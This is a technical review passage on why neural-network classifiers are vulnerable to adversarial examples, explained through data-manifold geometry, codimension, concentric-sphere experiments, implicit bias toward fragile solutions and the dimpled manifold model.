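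A classifier can quickly reach a loss of roughly ν log 2 using the high-variance directions alone, where ν measures how much the classes overlap in those directions. With an overlap of 1%, this loss is about 0.007, so training looks finished even though the slow part is still needed to reduce the loss further. If the classes don't overlap, the high-variance directions are enough for fast convergence to a robust boundary.

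Haldar and colleagues tested the predictions that an image classifier's robustness keeps improving long after its training loss has flattened, and that it improves faster with second-order methods, which adapt the step size to the curvature in each direction. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images, for 1,000 passes, using either Adam alone or Adam combined with KFAC, an approximate second-order method. They attacked the networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that increases the loss, up to a limit per pixel.

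The training loss was near zero after about ten passes, but accuracy under attack kept rising, and rose faster with KFAC. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3, a very large change for these images, accuracy reached about 80% on MNIST and 40% on FashionMNIST. An earlier study had reported 3.5% for an ordinarily trained MNIST network under the same limit. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, 4,000 passes with Adam alone gave about 60% at a limit of 8/255, compared with the 47% that Haldar and colleagues cite for a network trained on adversarial examples.

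These results agree with the predictions, but the ordinarily trained network's advantage over the one trained against attacks needs an explanation. Long training gives the winning class a very large lead in score. Once the lead passes about 100, the slope of the loss rounds to zero in standard 32-bit arithmetic, so PGD has no direction to follow and can fail even if the network isn't robust. An attack on the difference between the class scores would avoid this problem. The attacks could move in any direction, so the results also don't show whether the gain came from the low-variance directions.

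After adding batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's input using the mean and variance of the current batch, robustness no longer rose with training on any of the three datasets. Haldar and colleagues suggest that normalised networks tend towards equal margins for all examples instead of making the smallest margin as large as possible. The result they cite covers linear models and two-layer linear convolutional networks, so applying it to these classifiers is a conjecture. Their paper, *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, appeared in a journal in 2026.

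### From zero variance to large variance

The regression in He et al. also shows what happens when an irrelevant direction has as much variance as a relevant one. The table uses the same target, 10,000 examples and a step size of 0.5.

| Standard deviation in the irrelevant direction | Typical size of the fitted weight | Steps to remove 99% of the initial error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | not determined | never |
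| 0.001 | 14 | 9.2 million |
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 3,700 |
| 1 | 0.014 | 7 |

The noise variance affects both how fast the weight changes during training and the value it approaches. With zero variance, the gradient is zero and the weight keeps its starting value. With a small variance, a weak gradient moves the weight slowly towards a value that may be large, so the result depends on when training stops. With a large variance, a strong gradient quickly brings the weight close to zero. The network then learns to ignore the direction, because many training examples differ along it but have the same correct output.

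In a nonlinear network, this also depends on how training proceeds. Paccolat, Petrini and colleagues (2020), in *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets*, drew points from a Gaussian with equal variance in all d directions and labeled them by only one coordinate. Points between two parallel planes formed one class and the rest formed the other. The data fill the whole space, so the irrelevant directions are not normal directions.

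They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 10,000 units, subtracting its initial output and multiplying the difference by a factor α. In the lazy regime, α is large, so tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the labels, and the first-layer weights keep nearly the same random directions throughout training. In the feature-learning regime, α is very small (here, one millionth), so the weights must grow enormously before the output is large enough to fit the labels, and they can change direction as they grow.

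In the feature-learning regime, all examples contribute to the weight updates early in training. Their contributions have a consistent average along the relevant coordinate but cancel along an irrelevant one, except for a chance remainder of order 1/√n. Both kinds of weight eventually grow exponentially at the same rate, which makes the irrelevant weights' starting values negligible, but the irrelevant weights remain smaller by a factor of order √n, or about 100 for 10,000 examples. The remaining sensitivity along an irrelevant coordinate is therefore of order 1/√n relative to that along the relevant one, and it scales with n in the same way as the fitted weight in the last row of the table.

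Simulations in 5 and 10 dimensions confirmed the factor of √n and showed its benefit. In 10 dimensions, the theory implies that the test error falls as n^−0.36 in the lazy regime and n^−0.68 in the feature-learning regime, so ten times as much data divides the error by 2.3 and 4.8 respectively. To check that suppressing the irrelevant directions was the main cause of the improvement, Paccolat and colleagues shrank the data along those directions by a comparable factor and trained in the lazy regime. Performance then closely matched that of feature learning.

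The factor of √n also held for a cylindrical boundary in three dimensions, where the label depends on two coordinates. On MNIST, the error of a 16-layer convolutional network also fell faster with more data in the feature-learning regime. The irrelevant directions of MNIST are unknown, so this is only indirect evidence that the network suppressed them.

### Adding noise on purpose

If the normal directions have too little variance for the network to learn to ignore them, one can add noise to them. In the regression example, noise of size 0.2 in the normal coordinate raises s from 0.05 to about 0.21, which reduces the fitted weight from 0.28 to about 0.07 and the number of steps from 3,700 to about 215. Haldar and colleagues similarly argue that training on adversarial examples works because the perturbations increase the variance in the low-variance directions and speed up convergence there.

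He and colleagues show that, on a curved manifold, training on points displaced along the normals with their original labels amounts to fitting the reference function that is constant along every normal. This holds only if the displacements are shorter than the reach. On the unit circle, where the reach is 1, Gaussian noise along the radius with a standard deviation of 0.5 moves about 2.3% of points past the centre. Those points are closest to the opposite side of the circle but keep the label of the side they came from.

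Someone who doesn't know the manifold has to add noise in all directions, including along the manifold. The noise along the manifold changes the correct output, but the label stays the same. With g(x) = π sin(πx), whose slope reaches 9.9, a shift of 0.05 along x can make the label wrong by almost 0.5. Stronger noise therefore makes the network more stable off the manifold but less accurate on it.

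Jacobsen and colleagues compared several kinds of noise on known surfaces in three dimensions. Ambient noise moves a point in any direction. Tangent noise is ambient noise projected onto the tangent plane. Geodesic noise moves the point along the shortest path on the surface, so the point never leaves it. Brownian noise moves the point in many small random steps along the surface.

Small ambient noise acts like a penalty on the squared length of the input gradient, provided that the network already fits the data. Jacobsen and colleagues show that tangent noise penalises only the tangent component of the gradient. By the same algebra, normal noise would penalise only the normal component. Tangent noise can therefore improve predictions on the data manifold, but it does not penalise sensitivity to displacements off it.

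Their experiments measured error on the surface. They trained small networks on 200 points, used the best noise size for each method and averaged five runs. On the Swiss roll, with the error of training without noise set to 1, the results were:

- ambient noise: 1.00
- tangent noise: 0.62
- geodesic noise: 0.47
- Brownian noise: 0.46

The standard errors were about 0.19 for ambient noise and 0.06 to 0.07 for the others. On the other five surfaces, including a sphere and two rings, the differences were within the uncertainty. On the thinner ring, every kind of noise gave a higher average error than no noise. The evidence for geometry-aware noise therefore comes mainly from the Swiss roll.

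The shape of the roll explains why ambient noise doesn't help there. Neighbouring turns are a fixed distance apart, and a point that moves more than about half that distance across the gap is closer to the next turn, where the correct output can be very different. Tangent noise avoids most of this problem, but curvature still limits it. Where the surface bends like a circle of radius ρ, a tangent step of length t ends about t²/(2ρ) off the surface, so doubling the step quadruples the error. Geodesic and Brownian noise stay on the surface, and in the experiments they worked over a wider range of noise sizes than ambient or tangent noise. They can still be too strong, since a long enough walk along the surface also reaches points with a different correct output.

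## Concentric spheres: errors found without leaving the data

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a dataset in which the normal coordinate determines the label, so a correct classifier must respond to the normal direction. Every input lies on one of two spheres centred on the origin in 500 dimensions, the inner with radius 1 and the outer with radius 1.3. To draw a point, they took 500 independent Gaussian numbers, scaled the resulting vector to length 1 and, for the outer sphere, multiplied it by 1.3.

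Each sphere has codimension 1, so the only normal direction at a point is along the radius. The data span the whole input space, unlike Melamed and colleagues' sphere inside a linear subspace, so every first-layer weight receives a gradient.

### The slope along the radius

The inner point x and the outer point 1.3x lie on the same normal. If a network outputs −1 at x and +1 at 1.3x, its output rises by 2 over a distance of 0.3, so its average slope along the normal is about 6.7, whatever the architecture.

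The union of the two spheres has a reach of 0.15, because a point at radius 1.15 is equally near to both. The reference function gives each point the label of its nearest data point, so it is constant near each sphere and jumps at radius 1.15. A ReLU network is continuous, so it has to spread the jump over a range of radii.

For a ReLU network f without biases, the radial slope has an exact formula. Multiplying the input by a positive number c multiplies the output of every layer by c, so f(cx) = c·f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives

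x·∇f(x) = f(x)

Dividing by ‖x‖ gives a slope of f(x)/‖x‖ along the radius, so the output grows in proportion to the distance from the origin and never changes sign along a ray. Since f(1.3x) = 1.3f(x), the network puts x and 1.3x in the same class and gets exactly one of them wrong, which makes its accuracy 50% whatever its weights are.

Adding a single bias at the output removes this obstacle. Suppose h is a network without biases, and inputs with h(x) above a threshold t count as outer. The classification is perfect only if, at every inner point, h is below t and 1.3h, the value at the corresponding outer point, is above t. So h lies between t/1.3 and t on the inner sphere. The radial slope of h there equals h itself, so a perfect network of this kind has almost the same normal sensitivity everywhere on the inner sphere.

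### A boundary shaped like an ellipsoid

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network whose hidden units square their inputs. Up to a positive factor, its output is

q(x) = α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1

where z is the input after a rotation and the coefficients αᵢ come from the network's weights. A positive output means the outer sphere, so the decision boundary is an ellipsoid.

On the inner sphere the squares zᵢ² sum to 1, so the sum in q is a weighted average of the coefficients. The network classifies every inner point correctly only if no coefficient is above 1. On the outer sphere the squares sum to 1.69, so no coefficient may be below 1/1.69, or 0.592. To classify every point on both spheres correctly, the network needs all 500 coefficients to lie between 0.592 and 1.

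The gradient has coordinates 2αᵢzᵢ. At a point on the inner sphere, its two parts are

radial part = 2 Σ αᵢzᵢ²

(tangential part)² = 4 [Σ αᵢ²zᵢ² − (Σ αᵢzᵢ²)²]

The first is twice the weighted mean of the coefficients, with weights zᵢ², and the second is four times their weighted variance. At a typical point, the weights are spread evenly enough that the radial part is about twice the unweighted mean of the coefficients and the tangential part is about twice their standard deviation. Both parts are 1.3 times as large on the outer sphere.

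Suppose that half the coefficients are 0.55 and half are 1.05, so all of them are outside the correct range. Their mean is 0.8 and their standard deviation is 0.25, so the radial part of the gradient is about 1.6 and the tangential part about 0.5. The radial part, which is normal to the sphere, accounts for 91% of the gradient's squared length, compared with 0.2% for a random direction.

This network still makes almost no mistakes. It misclassifies an inner point only if more than 90% of the point's squared length falls in the 250 coordinates with the larger coefficient. For a random point, the share is close to 50%, and the probability that it exceeds 90% is below 1 in 10⁵⁰. But a typical inner point is only about 0.46 from the nearest misclassified point on the sphere, while two random inner points are about 1.41 apart. Straight outwards, the decision boundary is only 0.12 away.

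A network with a high normal share can therefore still make errors on the data manifold. Here, a high share means that the network's output changes mainly along the radial direction, which is the one that separates the two spheres. The errors come from the small remaining slope along the sphere, whose effect can add up over a long path through the 499 tangent directions.

### Searching on the sphere

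Gilmer and colleagues' main experiment used a ReLU network with two hidden layers, 1,000 hidden units and batch normalisation. They trained it with Adam on 50 million different points, then tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere and found no errors.

They then looked for errors with PGD, rescaling the point to its original length after each step. This kept the search on the sphere, so the correct label never changed. They found errors near almost every starting point. On the inner sphere, the mean distance to an error was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

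The distance of 0.18 is small compared with the spacing of the data but not with the gap between the classes, since even the best boundary, at radius 1.15, is only 0.15 from either sphere. The errors are informative because they are possible data points with an unambiguous label, so they cannot be explained as off-manifold inputs.

When the search ran for all 1,000 steps, it found worst-case errors, some far from the starting point. Gilmer and colleagues plotted the network's decisions on planes through the origin. On a plane spanned by two random directions, the decision boundary was close to a circle of radius 1.15. On a plane that contained a worst-case error, the network confidently assigned some points at radius 2 and beyond to the inner sphere. The network's response along the normal was about right in nearly every direction but badly wrong in a few.

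The effect depended on dimension. Gilmer and colleagues repeated the training in 10 to 100 dimensions, in steps of 10. Below 100 dimensions, the search eventually stopped finding errors, though it may have missed some. At 100, the mean distance levelled off at about 0.7, four times the value at 500.

The network with squared units suited the task, and with fresh data at every step it learned a perfect solution, with all 500 coefficients in the correct range. With only a million training examples, it again made no errors on 20 million random points, but most of its coefficients were wrong. The paper's main text reports 325 wrong coefficients out of 500 and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, while a histogram caption reports 394 and 10⁻¹¹, possibly from a different training run. An appendix repeats the rate of 10⁻²⁰, so the discussion below uses the main text's figures.

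More training can also make a perfect network worse. When Gilmer and colleagues initialised the network with squared units using correct coefficients, errors reappeared within 1,000 training steps. The average loss kept falling, but the loss at the worst points rose sharply. Training minimises the average loss, and errors that occur with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ contribute almost nothing to it.

A network can ignore many directions and still have a very low error rate. In 2,000 dimensions, a network with 1,000 squared units has at least 1,000 coefficients equal to zero. Gilmer and colleagues estimated that such a network had error rates of 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one. Along an ignored direction, the network's output does not change with radius, so it assigns every point to the inner sphere.

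### Moving training points along the normal

*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) tests the normal direction, with spheres of radius 1 and 1.1. It trains a ReLU network on 65,536 points, then moves each training point along the radius to the other sphere, which changes its correct label. The network misclassifies every moved point, although it classifies new random points well.

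A training point projected onto the other sphere looks like any other point of its new class, except that the original point, which has the opposite label, is only 0.1 away. All other training points are at least about 1.4 away. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) bases its analysis of the same kind of dataset on this relation between a training point and its projection.

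Here the model's sensitivity in the normal direction is too low near the training points. Its output should change sign within a distance of 0.1 along the radius, but it doesn't.

### From error rate to distance

Gilmer and colleagues proved that errors this close are partly a consequence of geometry. For any classifier, their theorem relates the share of the inner sphere that the classifier gets wrong to the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error.

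The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, a result about which shape of a given size has the smallest boundary. Among sets of a given area on a sphere, a cap (the part cut off by a plane) is furthest from the other points on average, so the best case is for the errors to form a cap.

In three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the area is a small patch around a pole, and its average distance from a random point is about 1.2. In 500 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of only 1/√500, or 0.045, so nearly all points are close to the equator, whichever pole one chooses. A cap with 1% of the area therefore extends down to 2.33 standard deviations, or 0.10, above the equator, which brings it within about 0.10 of a typical point.

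For accuracy p in n dimensions, the largest possible average distance is approximately Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a Gaussian distribution lies. In 500 dimensions this gives:

| Error rate on the inner sphere | Largest average distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10²⁰ | 0.41 |

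Doubling the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 requires reducing the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks to compare with this limit. They used three architectures, from the network with squared units to an eight-layer ReLU network with 29 million parameters, and training sets from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. Whenever the error rate during training was high enough to measure, the average distance was close to the limit. The large network and the simple one followed nearly the same curve.

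For this dataset, the theorem implies that if a classifier errs on 1% of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about 0.10. This limit holds for any architecture or training method, so once a network reaches it, only a lower error rate can move the errors further away.

The most accurate ReLU network was not quite at the limit, though. It made no errors on 10 million inner points, so its error rate was below about 3 in 10 million with 95% confidence. At that rate, the maximum possible average distance to the nearest error is at least 0.22. The measured distance was 0.18, and the search may have missed closer errors. A cap at an average distance of 0.18 would cover about 3 in 100,000 points, which would have produced nearly 300 errors in the test. The network's errors were therefore rarer and more widely scattered than those in a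 cap, and geometry alone does not explain how close they were.

### Classifiers without the problem

The limit applies only to classifiers that make errors. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, point out that a threshold at radius 1.15 makes none, and that no perturbation shorter than 0.15 changes its decision. This is the best possible result for these spheres. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes Gilmer and colleagues' result as covering even an optimal classifier, but the threshold is optimal and makes no errors, so the result does not cover it.

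*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) shows that a robust classifier can also be learned from the distances between points, without being given the radius. In high dimensions, two random inner points are about 1.41 apart, an inner and an outer point about 1.64, and two outer points about 1.84. Garg and colleagues link any two points closer than a threshold, 1.49 for these radii. The inner training points then form one tightly connected group, while the outer ones stay isolated. A new point is classified as inner if it joins the group.

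They prove that features computed from this graph separate the two spheres almost perfectly and do not change under perturbations of up to an eighth of the gap between the spheres, which is 0.0375 here. The proof needs a high dimension. Even in 500 dimensions, just under 1% of pairs of inner points are further apart than the threshold, so the inner group is not fully connected. Classifying by the nearest training point fails because an outer point is usually closer to inner training points than to other outer ones.

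Another objection is that the limit depends on data spread uniformly over a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues checked this on MNIST by treating as errors the 1% of images furthest out along the direction of greatest variance. The average distance to this error set was 6.59, compared with 1.3 for an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate. So no theorem of this kind can explain the network's fragility from its error rate alone. A network trained on adversarial examples had twice the error rate, 1.4%, but a larger estimated average distance of 5.0.

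Later work has extended the argument to other shapes. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) reviews such results for balls and cubes and applies the method to untrained convolutional networks. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the sphere result probably does not by itself explain adversarial examples in practice, since real images are not uniformly distributed on a sphere and may lie near a structured, low-dimensional surface.

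### Clusters that a simple network could separate safely

Errors on the sphere lie along directions in which the data vary. The same is true of clustered data, where the training method's role is clearer.

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) analysed inputs that form k clusters in D dimensions. Each cluster centre has length √D, and any two centres are nearly perpendicular, so they are about √(2D) apart. Each input is its cluster's centre plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of at most 1 in each coordinate. All points in a cluster have the same label, and each class has a fixed share of the clusters.

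A robust network for these data needs one ReLU unit per cluster. The unit for centre μ has input weights 4μ/D and a bias of −2, so its pre-activation is about 2 for points in its own cluster and about −2 for all others. Exactly one unit is active at a typical data point. Only a perturbation longer than √D/8 can change the decision.

Frei and colleagues study two-layer ReLU networks trained with the logistic or exponential loss and infinitely small steps. They prove that once the training loss is low enough, the weights converge in direction to a network that classifies new points accurately, but a perturbation of order √(D/k) changes its decision on almost every input. The perturbation's direction is the sum of all centres in one class minus the sum of all centres in the other, so it lies in the span of the cluster centres. Only its sign depends on the input, and the same direction works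 against every network trained this way.

With a million dimensions and 1,600 clusters, the robust network withstands perturbations of length 125, while a perturbation of length about 25, up to a constant factor, fools the trained one. The theorem covers many clusters only when the dimension D is large. If the cluster centres are perpendicular and the noise has standard deviation 1/√D, its conditions allow about 1,800 clusters in a million dimensions but only two in 784.

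### Why training prefers the fragile network

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022), which Frei and colleagues built on, gives an example that shows why. It has 784 training points in 784 dimensions, one on each coordinate axis at distance 28 from the origin, with half in each class. Several networks output exactly +1 or −1 at every training point, matching its label.

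The first network has a unit for each point xⱼ, with input weights 2xⱼ/D and a bias of −1. The second has input weights xⱼ/D and no bias, and every unit except the point's own has an input of exactly zero. A small push can therefore switch on all 392 units of the other class at once, and their small contributions add up. In the first network, the bias keeps these units off until the push reaches length 14.

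A third network has only two units, one for each class, whose weights are the sum of xⱼ/D over that class.

| Network | Sum of squared weights and biases | Distance to a changed decision |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per point, bias −1 | 1,572 | 14 |
| One unit per point, no bias | 785 | 1.4 |
| One unit per class, no bias | 3 | 1.0 |

With these losses, training favours small weights. Lyu and Li, and separately Ji and Telgarsky, had proved that the weights converge in direction to a candidate solution to the problem of minimising the sum of squared weights while giving every training point an output of at least 1 on the correct side. The robust network has a large sum of squares because every unit needs a large bias to stay off. For a linear classifier, smaller weights with the same outputs mean a larger distance to the boundary, but with ReLU units, keeping the weights small can conflict with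 keeping the boundary far away.

Vardi and colleagues proved that every such candidate is fragile when the training points are nearly perpendicular and there are not too many of them. With exactly perpendicular points in 784 dimensions, the proof covers up to 261. They went well beyond that limit in experiments, training networks on up to D^1.5 random points on a sphere in D dimensions, with D from 100 to 1,000, until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰. A perturbation in a single direction, with a length far below √D, then changed the decision on every point whose output was within 10% of the smallest. These points made up at least 92% of the training set. Networks with 100 units were about as fragile as networks with 8,000.

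Weight decay helps on a linear subspace but is unlikely to help here, because it favours small weights and the fragile solutions have the smaller weights.

The result depends on the labels and the type of unit. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved that, on clusters with perpendicular centres, gradient descent from small starting weights moves each hidden unit's weights towards an average of cluster centres, much as in the two-unit network above. When they trained the network to identify the cluster instead of the class, it learned the centres separately, and the resulting classifier withstood perturbations of order √D, the best possible. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) keeps the two class labels but replaces ReLU with a polynomial version, and finds that the units tend to align with individual centres, which also makes the network robust.

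Even when training favours a robust solution, it may take too long to reach it. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network with two ReLU units trained on two points on a line. Gradient descent moves the decision boundary towards the midpoint, the most robust position, but from almost every initialisation the remaining gap shrinks only as 1/ln t after t steps. Halving the gap that remains after 1,000 steps therefore takes about a million steps in total.

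## Curves and planes placed in more and more dimensions

Gilmer and colleagues found errors on the data manifold of the concentric spheres, which has codimension 1. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, looked for errors off the manifold instead. They chose curves and surfaces simple enough to sample densely, so that a network could classify the whole manifold correctly, and then placed the same points in spaces of more and more dimensions.

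### Circles with added coordinates

The CIRCLES dataset consists of two concentric circles, one per class, with radii 1 and 3 and 1,000 random training points on each. Every point has a coordinate of zero in each added dimension. However many dimensions are added, the best decision boundary is at radius 2 in the plane of the circles, a distance of 1 from every data point.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units and averaged the results over 20 training runs. They used two attacks, one that takes a single step of fixed length along the gradient of the loss and one that takes many small steps. Accuracy under both attacks fell steadily as the codimension rose, whether they trained with Adam or with stochastic gradient descent.

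The networks were large enough to do better. A ReLU network's decision boundary consists of flat pieces, so it crosses the plane of the circles in straight segments. Three segments are enough to separate the classes, and 23 are enough to keep the boundary at least 0.99 away from both circles.

They also measured the angle between each single-step perturbation and the space of normal directions. The last column of the table gives the result for random directions, which follows from the number of dimensions.

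| Codimension | Perturbations within 10° of the normal space | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

In codimension 1 the alignment is far above chance. But the only normal direction is the radius, which determines the label, as on the concentric spheres, so the alignment isn't a sign of fragility. In codimension 500 nearly every direction is close to the normal space, and the networks' perturbations were slightly less close to it than random ones. The 93% therefore isn't evidence that training favours normal directions.

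### Balls around the training points

Adversarial training replaces each training point with the worst perturbed copy an attack can find within a given distance. If the training succeeds, the network is correct in a ball around every training point. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that this isn't enough in high codimension, because the balls cover very little of the manifold's neighbourhood, the set of all inputs within the same distance of the manifold.

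For n training points on a surface of area A in D dimensions, and balls of radius ε no larger than the reach, their bound on the covered share of the volume simplifies to

2πnε² / (DA)

The PLANES dataset consists of two parallel 20 by 20 squares, one per class, set 2 apart along the last coordinate. The training points form a grid, with 450 points in the sparsest version. With balls of radius 1, the bound on the covered share is 29% in codimension 10, 3.5% in codimension 100 and 0.7% in codimension 500.

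The share shrinks because more of the neighbourhood's volume lies far from the squares as the codimension grows. In codimension 500, half the volume is more than 0.998 from the squares. At that distance, a ball of radius 1 around a training point extends only about 0.05 parallel to the squares, while neighbouring training points are about 1.4 apart.

But volume is a poor guide to the distance at which errors begin. The densest version of PLANES has 6,498 training points, and every point on the squares is within 0.25 of one of them. By Pythagoras, balls of radius 1 around the training points therefore contain every input within √(1 − 0.25²) ≈ 0.968 of the squares, whatever the codimension. In codimension 500, these balls still cover at most 10% of the neighbourhood of radius 1, because all but about a ten-millionth of its volume is more than 0.968 from the squares.

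In the experiments, adversarial training with a limit of 1 still left errors at distances below 1, and these distances shrank as the codimension rose. More training points helped, mainly in low codimension. With 6,498 points, any error closer than 0.968 means that the network was wrong inside one of the balls, so the error comes from a failure of training and not from incomplete coverage.

An appendix to the paper suggests a cause. In a two-dimensional version of PLANES, the adversarially trained network had almost no loss gradient near the data. The attack used in training takes steps that depend on the size of the gradient, and it drifted sideways and missed errors that attacks with fixed-length steps found.

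### Why nearest neighbours do better

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, correctly classified the adversarial examples made for the networks in every codimension. In CIRCLES, a push along the added coordinates adds the same amount to the squared distance from every training point, so the closest point and its label stay the same. In PLANES, if the training points form the same grid on both squares, the classifier's boundary is exactly halfway between the squares in any codimension.

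Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also prove a guarantee for curved manifolds. Let r be the distance from the data to the best boundary. The classifier is correct at every input within ε of the manifold if each point on the manifold has a training point within 2(r − ε). A method that guarantees correctness only in balls of radius r needs a training point within r − ε.

On flat data like PLANES, with intrinsic dimension d and r = 1, the ball-based method needs (2/√(1 + ε))^d times as many training points. For ε = 0.5, that is 2.7 times as many on a surface (d = 2) and about 18,000 times as many when d = 20. The ratio doesn't depend on the codimension. The guarantee also requires dense sampling, so it doesn't help on Gilmer and colleagues' 499-dimensional spheres.

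*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) builds on the same geometry and proposes a modified form of adversarial training. A training point's Voronoi cell is the set of inputs closer to it than to any other training point. On densely sampled data, these cells are long in the normal directions, whereas a ball has the same width in all directions.

### When the gap itself carries information

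Haldar and colleagues also use their clusters to relate codimension to the size of perturbations. Random shifts, with standard deviation τ in each of the D coordinates, move the clusters off a common d-dimensional subspace. They train the networks to convergence. An on-manifold attack moves the input within the subspace and tends to change the label that an ideal judge would give. An off-manifold attack moves the input perpendicular to the subspace and leaves the judge's label unchanged. This use of "off-manifold" is looser than the usual one, because the perpendicular part of a shift helps to identify the class.

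If k is the number of clusters and c the share of them in the smaller class, the theorem gives perturbations that change the decision with lengths of order

- off-manifold: d / (cτ√(k(D − d)))
- on-manifold: √d / (c√(k(2 + τ²)))

The off-manifold perturbation is proportional to the sum of one class's perpendicular shifts minus the sum of the other's. At convergence, the first-layer weights are combinations of training inputs, so their perpendicular parts are combinations of the same shifts, apart from a little noise. Each shift has length of about τ√(D − d), so shifts get longer as the codimension D − d grows, and longer shifts make the trained network respond more strongly.

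The theorem requires τ² to be at most of order d/D, so the shifts can't grow without limit. With τ² = d/D and d = 100, raising D from 200 to 2,000 lowers the off-manifold bound by a factor of 1.4, and any further increase in D lowers it by less than 3%. Over the same increase from 200 to 2,000, the bound on the change to any single coordinate falls by a factor of 4.8. It continues towards zero as D grows, because roughly the same length is spread over more coordinates.

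The theorem's conditions, taken literally, require more than 70 million intrinsic dimensions even for two clusters, so the simulations test its predicted trends well outside the range where it applies. Haldar and colleagues trained networks with 2,000 hidden units and recorded the perturbation size that reduced accuracy to 10%. With d fixed at 100, this size, measured in Euclidean distance, followed the predicted trends as D grew.

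As D increased, the share of an unrestricted attack's length that lay within the subspace also shrank. A random direction shows the same pattern, with its expected share of squared length within the subspace falling from 50% at D = 200 to 5% at D = 2,000. The attack's decline alone therefore doesn't show that the networks had become more sensitive off the manifold.

In another simulation, D stayed at 2,000 and networks became more robust as d rose. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to the smaller dimension gap. But their cluster centres have a typical length of √d, so raising d from 100 to 400 also doubles the typical distance between clusters. That alone could make the networks more robust.

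### What else changes with codimension

Adding coordinates that are always zero leaves the data unchanged, but it usually changes the network's starting weights. Training never changes the weights on those coordinates, by the argument for linear subspaces, so their starting size affects the slope along those coordinates even after training. The table gives the typical slope along the added coordinates for three choices of first-layer weight variance. The values come from the formula for linear subspaces, applied to data in a plane with half the units active and output weights fixed at ±1/√m.

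| Added coordinates | Variance 1/D | Variance 1/12 | Variance 1/(2D²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 2.0 | 0.049 |
| 500 | 0.71 | 4.6 | 0.022 |

The same increase in codimension can therefore leave normal sensitivity almost unchanged, raise it sevenfold or reduce it sixfold. With the common choice of a variance proportional to 1/D, nearly all of the effect is present after the first ten coordinates.

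Even a slope of 0.71 would hardly matter on CIRCLES. Suppose the output rises from −5 on the inner circle to +5 on the outer one. Its slope along the radius is 5, and the boundary is 1 away. Adding a perpendicular slope of 0.71 shortens the distance to about 0.99. Shortening it to 0.58 would require an added slope ten times larger.

The steady decline that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell observed therefore probably involves more than the untouched weights at their starting scale. Growth in the output weights may also contribute, because it multiplies the slope along the added coordinates. When the starting weights have a variance of 1/D, those on the two useful coordinates start smaller as D rises. In He and colleagues' deep linear networks, useful weights that start too small cause the later layers to grow, which increases normal sensitivity. An experiment could test this by adding coordinates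 while holding the size of the starting weights on the two useful coordinates fixed.

Adding dimensions can also change the length of the inputs. Padding with zeros doesn't, but when Haldar and colleagues padded images with grey pixels of value 0.5, each pixel added 0.25 to the squared length. Training also changes the weights on grey pixels, while the weights on zeros stay the same. If every coordinate has size 1, the push of length 7.2 from the linear subspace example falls from 26% of an input's length in 784 dimensions to 7% in 10,000. The network then looks more fragile relative to the length of its inputs, although the distance to the boundary is the same.

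Limits on the change per coordinate have a similar effect, because they allow a larger total change in more dimensions. A limit of 0.1 allows a total length of 0.35 in 12 dimensions and 2.2 in 502. Haldar and colleagues found that under such limits, the strength needed for a successful attack kept falling as D increased, but multiplying it by √D gave a trend similar to the one for attacks limited by Euclidean length. Much of the apparent increase in vulnerability therefore came from allowing the attack a larger total change.

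### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose an explanation for how the decision boundary ends up so close to the data. In a usually short clinging phase, the boundary moves towards the data manifold and settles along it. In a slower dimpling phase, it bends slightly to one side or the other so that each training point gets the right label. An adversarial perturbation then only has to cross a shallow dimple.

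They compare the boundary to a sheet of metal. Each misclassified example acts like a small hammer blow that pushes the sheet towards the example and past it. Where the sheet starts well above the manifold, only one class has examples on the wrong side, so all the blows push it down. Once it reaches the manifold, the two classes push it in opposite directions.

According to the same account, networks develop steep slopes perpendicular to the data because steep slopes make the labels easier to fit. Near a flat manifold, the output can be written as h(x) + sy, where x is the position along the manifold, y the height above it and s the normal slope. The boundary is at y = −h(x)/s. If h is 2 at a training point, the dimple there has depth 2 when s is 1 but only 0.1 when s is 20, so a steeper slope lets the network fit the same labels with a flatter boundary.

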